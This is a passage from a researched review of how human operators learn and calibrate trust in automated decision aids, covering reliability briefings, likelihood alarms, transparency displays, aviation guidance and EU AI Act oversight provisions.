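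The students' estimates did not match the aid's true reliability at first. After the aid performed poorly for a while, their estimates stayed lower even once it had recovered. They accepted advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were, so two people with the same opinion of an aid may use it differently because one is more self-confident.

Poor performance by the aid also caused people's estimates of its reliability to diverge from how often they accepted its advice. The lack of a link between trust and acceptance among Masalonis's briefed controllers may therefore reflect a fairly common pattern.

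Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted several models of learning to the estimates of 240 students from these experiments and a related one. The simplest successful model, called the delta rule, moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that did best in seven of the eight experimental conditions uses two such estimates, one slow and one fast. In this model, the person normally answers with the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed.

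In one group, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the gap needed for a switch. A person with these values who expects the aid to be right 78% of the time will lower that to 76% after one error. After a second error in a row, the fast estimate takes over and their answer drops to 33%. One correct recommendation then brings it back to 74%. So people can react sharply to a couple of errors while their underlying opinion stays stable.

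In this model, a briefing would set the starting estimate. After n outcomes, its weight in the slow estimate is (1 − α)ⁿ. Average slow rates (α) ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so after 40 outcomes the starting estimate would still have a weight of about 20% to 67%. An inaccurate briefing could therefore mislead people for some time, even if they learned after every case whether the aid was right.

People also seem to discount what they are told. In one experiment, participants read that the aid had been right 90% of the time in the past, and it was right 90% of the time at first. The average starting estimates in the fitted model were between 77% and 84%, compared with 67% to 74% in an experiment with no such statement. The comparison is rough because the aids also differed in their early performance. The response slider began at 50% each time, which may have pulled everyone's answers towards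 the middle.

Students differed in how they learned, and some hardly seemed to learn at all. In the experiment with the 90% statement, the aid's reliability later dropped for 40 ships and then recovered. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fit best for 47% where reliability dropped to 70%, and for 26% where it dropped to 50%. Some of these students may not have been trying to track the aid's reliability, but a fall of 20 percentage points is large, and they had feedback on every ship.

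### The first failure and the sixth

The aids in these experiments gave advice. Other automation acts by itself, for example by sending one of two conflicting aircraft to a different altitude. Researchers call this a higher degree of automation. The operator's job is then to notice when the automation fails to act.

An experiment with 192 people in Perth tested whether a simpler aid helps people notice when automation fails. It highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left people to resolve the conflicts themselves, whereas the more advanced automation resolved conflicts for them. Some participants had one of these and some had both. The automation failed only once.

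When only the advanced automation failed, people who also had the highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the advanced automation alone, and 8 percentage points fewer missed it. When both failed on the same conflict, 15 points more missed it. People who had only the highlighting did worst, with 42 points more missing the conflict that it failed to highlight. They seem to have used the highlighting to decide where to look, and so had little chance of finding a conflict elsewhere.

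In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students either highlighting or automation that resolved conflicts. Each kind failed on six of 30 conflicts. The students with highlighting dealt faster with the conflicts that the automation had missed.

The two experiments measured somewhat different things, but the number of failures could explain much of the difference in their results. A person who has seen highlighting miss several conflicts knows that an unmarked pair may be dangerous. Before the first miss, people know this only if someone tells them. If this explanation is right, contextual reliability information is most useful early on, and for tools that fail so rarely that people may never learn from experience.

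Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants every three minutes about their trust, workload and fatigue. People dealt with fewer of the conflicts the automation missed after their workload or fatigue had risen, and with more of them after their trust had risen above its usual level. A theory of complacency would suggest the opposite effect of trust. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust went with slower responses, so trust does not consistently predict how well people catch the automation's failures.

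### When the briefing goes out of date

A briefing describes an aid as it was when tested. New routes, faulty sensors or a software change can later make the aid less reliable, with no warning to its users. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, investigated how much reliability an aid must lose before people report the decline.

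In the reanalysed experiment, 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid. During training, usually on 60 screens, participants learned how reliable the aid was (75% or 90%). Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought its overall reliability had declined. Each person completed 12 such scenarios.

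The fitted model gives these chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 screens:

| Actual loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The chance of having reported a loss of reliability rose with the number of screens. After 20 screens, it was only about 14% for even a 10-point loss with either aid, and it took about 40 screens to reach 50%. For a 5-point loss, reaching 50% took 60 to 80 screens with the aid that started at 75% reliability and 80 to 100 with the one that started at 90%.

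Tan and colleagues suggest that experience with a good aid makes people more conservative about reporting a decline, because they attribute early errors to chance. Signal detection measures support this. If a report after a 5-point loss counts as a hit and a report after no loss as a false alarm, c is about 0 for the 75% aid and 0.62 for the 90% aid, so people who started with the better aid were more reluctant to report a decline. They were also better at telling a real decline from chance errors (d′ was 1.50, against 0.97 for the 75% aid), probably because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth.

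Working controllers would probably take longer to notice a decline in the aid's reliability. The participants in this experiment knew that a decline was possible, had the job of reporting it and checked every answer. A briefed controller who checks the aid less in normal traffic will see fewer of the errors that would show that the briefing is out of date.

Chance also limits how soon anyone could notice a change in an aid's reliability. Suppose an aid that used to be right 95% of the time in normal traffic is now right only 90% of the time. Someone would need to check about 290 of its judgements to tell these rates apart with no more than a 5% risk of error in either direction. A controller who has mostly stopped checking in normal traffic will take a long time to reach that number, but an engineer could routinely compare the aid's output with recorded traffic and tell the instructors when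 the briefing needs to change.

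## Reliability information shown with each alert

Instead of briefing operators beforehand, designers can show reliability information with each alert, and they have tried two kinds of display. A confidence display shows the tool's estimate of how likely it is to be right, as a percentage, a word or a colour. An alarm with several such levels is a likelihood alarm, and one that is only on or off is a binary alarm. A transparent display shows the basis for the advice, such as the factors the tool used and the value it assigned to each.

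### An icing aid with a changing confidence level

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, which changed with conditions.

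The pilots who saw the confidence level had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, so the display seems to have made them more willing to question their own actions.

The confidence levels in this experiment were unusually informative. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high and on only 25% when it was low. If the two levels were equally common and there were two possible answers, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would be right 82% of the time. Pilots commonly reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice. That is a good rule,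 but it involves no more checking than always agreeing, and it fails whenever low-confidence advice is correct.

### Likelihood alarms and false alerts

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. The hope is that people who have learned to ignore an alarm with many false alerts will still respond to the alerts it marks as most certain.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with one, two and three alert levels, using 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtractions to order chemicals while an automatic system checked about six containers a minute. After an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other data to look at. All three versions of the alarm gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. After a practice block, the experimenters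 told the students how often each level was right.

| Version | Alert | How often it was right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students with likelihood alarms did not act on significantly fewer alerts in total, but they acted on fewer false ones. Nobody could tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so these counts imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three. The number of misses did not differ significantly.

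Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with a three-level alarm treated yellow almost like green. The students may in effect have turned it into a binary alarm with a stricter threshold, which the designer could have set in the first place. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared a three-level alarm with a strict binary alarm and found that both improved joint sensitivity over a lenient binary alarm. The strict alarm missed more than the others by itself, but person and alarm together missed the least when they used it. Presumably people took its alerts more seriously because a larger share of them were true.

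Like a briefing, a displayed confidence level can lead operators to make more false alarms. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that a target was present. On clear images, the students' false-alarm rate was 26% when the aid was 25% confident, 40% at 50% confidence and 63% at 75%. Spain and Bliss compare this increase to automation bias.

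But the confidence figures were accurate, so the students had good reason to report more targets when the figure was higher. Their average scores imply that they were right about 70% of the time when the aid was 75% confident, whereas reporting a target on all those images would have made them right 75% of the time. If missing a target is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, they gave the figure too little weight, as people usually do with good advice.

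In the same experiment, Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, though its confidence figures were equally accurate for both groups. When the image was poor and the aid was 50% confident, which is no help, the false-alarm rate was 68% with the "advanced" aid and 58% with the "obsolete" one. General praise for a tool can therefore raise acceptance even when the confidence figure doesn't justify it.

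### X-ray screening at three levels of reliability

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked whether the best alarm format depends on how reliable the aid is. Eighteen graduate students had nine seconds per image to look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-rays of bags, and 30% of the bags contained one of these items. The students were in three groups of six, with aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. Each group knew how accurate its aid was.

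Every student judged 100 images with each of three formats. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The third format, which Zhou calls automated decision, was a binary alarm that hid the images it classified as safe, so the student rechecked only the rest. Because hiding images changes the task, Zhou compared sensitivity only between the binary and likelihood alarms.

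With the binary alarm, the students' sensitivity (d′) rose with the aid's reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 and then 2.8. With the likelihood alarm, it rose between 70% and 80% reliability but fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the 2.56 that the aid would have scored alone. The interaction between alarm type and reliability was significant (F(2,15) = 7.05, p = 0.007), but the two formats differed significantly only at 90% reliability (p = 0.003). Zhou's advice to use likelihood alarms with less reliable aids is therefore based more on the students' preferences than on their performance.

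Zhou's settings for the aid show why grading can help less when the aid is good. The table gives, for each message, the chance that the bag contains a forbidden item.

| Message | 70% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% | 79% |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% | 5% |
| Likelihood: "Danger" | 69% | 89% |
| Likelihood: "Warning" | 41% | 43% |
| Likelihood: "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% |
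| Likelihood: "Safe" | 9% | 2% |
| Images with a "Warning" or "Possible safe" | 64 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

With the 70% reliable aid, the two middle messages appeared on most images and distinguished those images from more certain ones. With the 90% reliable aid, the messages appeared on only 16% of images, which were the hardest to search.

This explains why the likelihood alarm stopped helping, but not why it did harm. A student could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", which would have reproduced the binary alarm. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion when following the aid would have worked well. That may be right, but Zhou doesn't report the students' criterion or their separate hit and false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether they overruled correct "Danger" messages, rejected correct "Safe" ones or became more willing to report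 in general. The result also comes from six people. Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which is awkward because one whole group's average accuracy was also below the aid's.

Zhou estimates that most of the students would have had a d′ of about 2 without help. If so, the 70% reliable aid with the binary alarm made them slightly worse than they would have been alone, although their score was 70% higher than the aid's.

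The only significant difference in trust ratings between formats was in perceived reliability in the 90% group, where automated decision scored highest. In interviews, students in the 70% group called automated decision unacceptable and felt they had to check every "Safe" image. Those in the 90% group were willing to follow it, even though it made checking impossible. The format would hide 9 of 30 forbidden items at 70% reliability and 3 of 30 at 90%. Whether hiding three is tolerable depends on what the items are, not on how much people trust the aid.

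### How sure the aid is, or what its advice rests on

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence and transparency in the same experiment. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and allow for hazards such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice, and then learned whether they had been right.

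In half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the aid gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. A student could compare these with the map and notice a missing hazard or a wrong number. The aid sometimes made such errors and still recommended the right vehicle, so an error alone didn't justify rejecting the advice.

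About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. The table's right-hand columns cover only those students.

| | Less transparent | More transparent | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
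| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion for accepting (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Transparency helped students tell correct advice from wrong advice, but nearly all of the gain came from accepting more correct advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Transparency also sped up correct decisions by about a second, reduced workload and slightly raised trust.

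Tatasciore and colleagues describe the lower criterion as a bias towards agreeing with the aid, which sounds worse than it is. If people accept more correct advice and the same amount of wrong advice, then by definition c falls by half as much as d′ rises, which is roughly what happened. At these sensitivities, with advice that is right three times out of four and both errors equally bad, the best criterion is between −0.5 and −0.6. The students moved towards it but still accepted advice too rarely.

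Confidence information had no overall effect. Students who saw it had a d′ of 1.98 and a criterion of −0.33, against 1.99 and −0.31 for those who did not. Those who saw it clearly used it, accepting more advice of both kinds when the aid was highly confident and less when it was somewhat confident. The two levels were equally common, so the changes cancelled out. A briefing about the situations where an aid is weak is meant to produce the same pattern of acceptance.

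However, the students did not shift their criterion enough when the aid was highly confident. The best criterion for people with their sensitivity is about −0.2 when the aid is somewhat confident, which they came close to, and −1.2 when it is highly confident, which they were far from. They were right on about 88% of the highly confident recommendations and would have been right on 90% if they had accepted them all. Even perfect use of the confidence levels would have raised overall accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, so a null result is not surprising.

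The criterion for highly confident advice is also imprecise, because each student saw only five wrong recommendations of that type in each block of 100 missions.

### Transparency with a better and a worse aid

A companion study, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of task to test whether transparency prevents the errors that come with very reliable and less reliable aids. The 193 participants used an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The instructions described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as highly reliable but not perfect. One display showed the aid's final score for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how the aid had calculated it.

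Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if they were also right about the information's accuracy, which is a fair test of whether they had understood the advice.

With the simpler display, people scored fewer hits when the aid was less reliable. The fuller display removed this difference. When people can see that a calculation is right, the aid's earlier mistakes give them less reason to reject it.

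Showing the calculation in the fuller display did not help people catch the 90% reliable aid's errors. They rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they rejected more of the wrong advice from the 65% reliable aid (76%) than from the 90% reliable one (p = 0.02). However, the evidence that the fuller display made rejection depend more on reliability is weak, because the interaction between display and reliability was not significant (p = 0.12).

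Gegoff and colleagues think people looked less closely at the calculation when they had learned that the aid was usually right. They didn't record eye movements, so people may instead have looked and missed the error. The lower rejection rate had a limited effect because the better aid made fewer errors. In 120 missions, it gave at most 12 wrong recommendations, of which people accepted about four at most. The worse aid gave up to 42, of which they accepted up to ten.

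### Why the results conflict

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that studies in which graded alarms helped often gave people a second task. Knowing which advice to verify is more useful to someone with little time to verify it. The best support comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), a dual-task experiment in which likelihood alarms improved performance on both tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their responses to alerts with either format. It made them worse at their other task with the binary alarm but not with the likelihood alarm, probably because they could then save their checks for the doubtful alerts.

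Having a second task does not by itself make graded alerts more useful. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments had to keep a cursor on target while watching for traffic conflicts. They detected conflicts no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one, and under the neutral alert setting their tracking was worse with three levels. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also found no advantage for likelihood alarms when they made the raw data harder to check, although that is when a guide to which alerts need checking should be most useful.

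How well the levels separate right answers from wrong ones explains more of the results. *Beyond Accuracy* likewise argues that AI confidence scores help people more when the AI is reliably less confident in its wrong answers. In the icing experiment, it was usually best to reject low-confidence advice, and in the chemical plant it was best to ignore yellow alerts. With the uninhabited vehicles, even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so the level alone was never a reason to reject it. About half of the borderline cases that Wickens and Colcombe's middle alert marked were conflicts. The alert indicated that a case was hard, which pilots could probably see for themselves.

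Stating an aid's confidence in more detail doesn't help either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley gave the aid's confidence as odds, such as 39 to 1, and as a percentage. Neither improved people's use of the aid.

Displays also differ in whether they give people something to check. A percentage can change how much evidence people ask for before accepting advice, but it is not evidence about the particular vehicle or aircraft. In the 2024 experiment, confidence levels shifted this criterion but left sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, unchanged. Showing the calculation improved sensitivity. However, people may not check the information they are shown. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency reduced sensitivity, perhaps because a detailed display looks convincing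 to someone who doesn't compare it with the raw data.

### Keeping the checks

One remedy is to combine the two, so that low confidence prompts people to check the information on the display. Wiczorek and Manzey got their best results from likelihood alarms with an option to check the raw data. Tatasciore and colleagues expected the same benefit but did not find it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected 75% of the wrong advice with the more transparent display and 74% with the less transparent one. The students had only one task and could see all the raw data in both conditions, so they may not have needed a prompt. The combination is more promising for busy operators, who have to choose what to check.

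A conflict-detection aid might usefully show the route its prediction assumes next to the aircraft's actual track. A controller could then quickly see when an aircraft has left its planned route, which is the weakness Masalonis's briefing described, and would have a specific reason to doubt that alert. The controller would also have a reason to accept alerts for aircraft that are still on their routes.

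Reliability information attached to alerts can't help when the aid misses a problem and gives no alert. In the chemical plant, likelihood alarms reduced unnecessary repairs but not misses, and in the vehicle experiments every error came with a recommendation that people could examine. Zhou's "Possible safe" message is a partial exception, because it indicated uncertainty about a bag that the aid had not flagged. The equivalent in air traffic control would be to mark every aircraft that has left its flight plan, whether or not the aid predicts a conflict. Controllers would then know where to look for conflicts themselves, but in a sector with many such aircraft, they could soon find the marks as easy to ignore as false alarms.

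## What aviation guidance and EU law say operators must be told

In the FAA's 2019 handbook for people who design decision-support tools or train their users, Zingale and Woroch recommend that trainers explain when a tool is more and less reliable and use practice problems to show users when to consider alternatives. They recommend that designers put the same reliability information in a prominent place on the main display, where users can see it immediately.

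Users were often told much less than this. *TFM Tools* (Masalonis, Woroch and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five training modules for air traffic tools. Zingale and Woroch report that these materials did not typically cover reliability.

### The evidence behind the FAA's advice

To support the training guideline, Zingale and Woroch cite the 2003 air traffic control experiment and two later studies as evidence that learning about a tool's reliability helps users establish trust in it. But in the 2003 experiment, the briefed controllers trusted their aid less in Free Flight, as the training intended. Zingale and Woroch don't mention this, the extra false alarms, or the rise in unquestioning acceptance.

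The display guideline is based on the FAA's 2017 rerouting experiment, in which novices who knew when the tool was reliable chose better routes under high workload. The handbook does not cite the 2019 follow-up by the same two researchers, which made that benefit much less certain. Zingale and Woroch acknowledge that little research exists on these tools in air traffic control and present their guidelines as the best available so far.

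Zingale and Woroch also advise designers to state a tool's reliability so that people use it effectively. They base this on Wiegmann's laboratory study, in which participants who agreed with the 80% reliable aid on about 95% of trials did better than those who agreed on about 82%. They conclude that people need reliability information to avoid the worse strategy. Two years earlier, Woroch and colleagues had used the same study as a reason not to give percentages. The handbook doesn't mention that Wiegmann's participants, unlike controllers, had no data of their own to check.

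Another guideline is to show a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. The hypothetical conflict-detection aid described earlier meets this threshold because it is right 80% of the time on average, but it is right only 65% of the time when aircraft leave their plans. If designers apply the guideline to each kind of traffic separately, the aid should give no answer when aircraft leave their plans, and controllers might take the lack of an answer as a sign of safety.

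The handbook's main warning about complacency is that users may keep relying on a tool without noticing that it has failed. Zingale and Woroch therefore recommend a conspicuous signal, such as a flashing "No Data" message. This helps only if the software can detect its own failure. For example, a conflict-detection aid that is still checking an aircraft's old route will seem to be working normally.

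The FAA's general design rules focus more on checking. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) recommends that decision aids warn users about problems beyond the aid's capability, show how certain each analysis is and why, and keep the underlying data available for verification.

The 2003 edition of that standard also recommends training users to recognise automation bias. It says such training is likely to reduce new users' commission errors, but less likely to reduce omission errors or experts' errors. It recommends that users learn where automation performs well and where it may be unreliable, or "when or when not to question the automation". It also says users must learn not to accept a decision aid's recommendations categorically.

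The two pieces of advice are hard to follow together. A controller who has learned when not to question an aid is allowed to accept its judgements unchecked in normal traffic, and controllers in the 2003 experiment may have done just that. On that reading, controllers who accept some judgements without question are following the standard, and the training fails only if they also do so in traffic where the aid is weak.

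### The European trust principles

European guidance from the same year is more explicit about the kind of trust training should produce. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, 2003) sets out 22 voluntary principles for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management (ATM) across Europe. Kelly recommends that training give controllers an appropriate level of trust, not "blind or uncritical" trust, and make them distrust a tool where it is unreliable. Trainers should explain why and in what conditions a tool may make errors, let controllers practise dealing with common errors in a simulator, and test their understanding.

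Kelly expects trust to grow if controllers find ways to compensate for a tool's errors, which is reasonable when those ways work. But the students in Dzindolet's study trusted an aid more once they knew why it might err, even when it didn't deserve their trust, so growing trust does not show that the training has worked.

Kelly recommends using questionnaires with rating scales to track trust during simulations. A companion literature review (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003) compares trust with reliability and distinguishes four cases: justified trust, justified distrust, overtrust and undertrust. An evaluator could apply this scheme to each kind of traffic separately and still miss a rise in unquestioning acceptance. The 2003 briefing would probably have passed this evaluation, because trust fell where the aid was weak.

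Kelly also wants designers to make misses as rare as possible, since controllers will tolerate some false alarms from a system that never misses a real close conflict. Based on experience with short-term conflict alerts, Kelly suggests that a false alarm rate of "a few per cent" is acceptable. If that means a few per cent of all alerts, controllers would be right to accept nearly every alert. But if it means a few per cent of safe aircraft pairs, most alerts could still be false, as they were with the American aid in the Washington traffic.

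Kelly and the FAA's 2003 standard both warn against uncritical acceptance. But none of this guidance treats reliability information as something that could increase such acceptance.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes some of this information compulsory for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.

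Article 13 comes close to a legal duty to supply contextual reliability information, but the information goes to the organisation, which then has to train its staff. The article does not expressly require a separate accuracy figure for each circumstance. A provider could write that an aid is right 80% of the time and less accurate when aircraft leave their flight plans. That would be true of the hypothetical aid, but a controller could not work out from it that the aid is right 95% of the time in normal traffic, or whether to expect misses or false alerts when it is wrong.

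Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use that output. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, in the wording reproduced by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

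Researchers usually use "automation bias" only for errors, but the EU AI Act uses it for the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output, whether or not the output is right. The acceptance that Masalonis considered generally appropriate could therefore count as automation bias under Article 14.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong prompts after learning about such errors. Article 14 sets no limit on how much wrong advice overseers may accept, and does not require providers to measure how much they do accept. A provider could describe the system's weak spots to satisfy Article 13, add a paragraph on automation bias to help satisfy Article 14, and never find out whether describing the weak spots had increased that bias.

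### How far the Act reaches air traffic tools

Many conflict-detection aids may not count as AI systems under the Act. Its definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A conventional aid that projects flight plans forward could therefore fall outside the definition, however much harm its errors can do. Aids that learn from data would meet it, and slides published by ICAO list conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

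The system also has to be a safety component, a term that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only to assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not qualify. A conflict-detection aid should qualify because its purpose is to keep aircraft apart. A rerouting tool like the one in the 2017 experiment is harder to classify because planners use it to reduce delay as well as to avoid storms.

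Even then, Articles 13 and 14 mostly apply to civil aviation indirectly. Aviation has its own safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), under which the European Commission makes detailed rules. Article 108 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it makes such rules about AI safety components. This gives the Commission more freedom than a duty to copy the requirements would.

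According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the changes, the 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. Two of the seven are in the section on air traffic controllers. The preamble calls the change a technical correction, but it matters here because controllers would normally learn about a tool's weaknesses in training.

In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover human factors and apply both to AI that assists people and to AI that works with them as a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, including the regulations on controller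 licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment.

The EU has also postponed the Act's own high-risk requirements. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. When Articles 13 and 14 will apply in air traffic control rooms depends on when the aviation rules change, not on these dates alone.

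The European Union also relaxed the Act's more general duty on AI literacy in 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development.

### Testing whether a briefing works

A briefing should make controllers more sceptical where the aid is weak and help them get more from it elsewhere. To test for both effects, an evaluator needs four measures for each kind of traffic: hits, false alarms, the shares of right and wrong advice that controllers accept, and how often they check the radar data first.

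In the invented test below, a briefed and an unbriefed group of controllers each judge 200 pairs of aircraft in normal traffic and 200 when aircraft leave their flight plans. Half the pairs in each set are conflicts and half are safe. The aid is wrong on 20 pairs in the first set and 70 in the second. Its silence counts as advice that a pair is safe, and controllers accept advice when their final answer agrees with it.

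| | Normal, unbriefed | Normal, briefed | Off-plan, unbriefed | Off-plan, briefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1–10) | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Hits, out of 100 | 85 | 90 | 70 | 67 |
| False alarms, out of 100 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| Right advice accepted | 92% | 96% | 86% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 75% | 46% | 69% |
| Advice checked before answering | 70% | 45% | 75% | 60% |

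The briefing looks successful when judged by trust ratings, which rise in normal traffic and fall sharply in off-plan traffic. But overall accuracy barely changes, from 81% to 80%, and both hits and false alarms rise over the whole test, as they did in 2003.

In normal traffic, the briefed group accepts eight more pieces of correct advice and five more of incorrect advice, so it gets three more answers right. The extra acceptance is justified there if misses and false alarms are equally bad. In off-plan traffic, the group accepts seven more pieces of correct advice but 16 more of incorrect advice, so it gets nine more answers wrong. Sensitivity there falls from 1.37 to 1.08, which means the group becomes worse at telling conflicts from safe pairs as well as more willing to report conflicts. The briefing was about off-plan traffic and failed there, although the controllers say they trust the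 aid much less in that traffic.

The evaluator should also separate false alerts from missed conflicts. In off-plan traffic, the aid misses 40 conflicts. The unbriefed group fails to report 20 of them, and the briefed group fails to report 29. The instructor could then tell controllers that the aid tends to miss conflicts when aircraft leave their plans, and that they need to search for these conflicts themselves.

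Records of checking help explain why controllers accept wrong advice. Here the briefed group checks less in off-plan traffic, so a clearer briefing might help. If that group had checked more and still accepted more wrong advice, it would be more likely that controllers couldn't judge the traffic even when they looked, and they would need practice or a better display. A third group that judges the same pairs without the aid would show how often controllers reach the aid's answer on their own.

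The hardest part of the test is collecting enough wrong advice, because a good aid rarely gives any. In normal traffic, where this aid is wrong on one pair in ten, the evaluator would need nearly 600 pairs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of wrong advice that controllers accept, even if every answer were independent. Adding errors to the aid would shorten the test, but controllers would probably check a less accurate aid more often, so the results would understate how much wrong advice they accept at work.
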